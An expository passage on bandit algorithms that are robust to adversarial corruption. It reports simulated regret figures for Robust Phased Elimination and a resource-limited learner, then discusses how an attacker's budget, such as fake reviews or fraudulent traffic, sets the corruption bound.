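In simulations by Bogunovic and colleagues, Robust Phased Elimination had considerably lower regret without an attack when it was given the true budget C, because it could drop arms much faster. Under attack, the versions with and without the budget behaved similarly. Wang, Li and colleagues gave their learner with limited resources a valid upper bound on C and simulated 20,000 rounds. At C = 400, its regret was 1.33% of the best possible reward, compared with 2.01% for a non-robust version. At C = 0, both had 0.76%, which suggests that the bound was exact there and that the experiment does not measure how much a loose bound increases regret.

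Whether such a bound exists depends on what limits the adversary. If a competitor can buy at most 500 fake reviews, Γ is at most 500, which is below √T = 1,000 for a million rounds. If a platform knows only that at most 1% of its traffic is fraudulent, its bound is Γ = 0.01·T. Its clean regret grows in proportion to T, at about 2% of the visitors for each inferior ad, even in months when nobody attacks.
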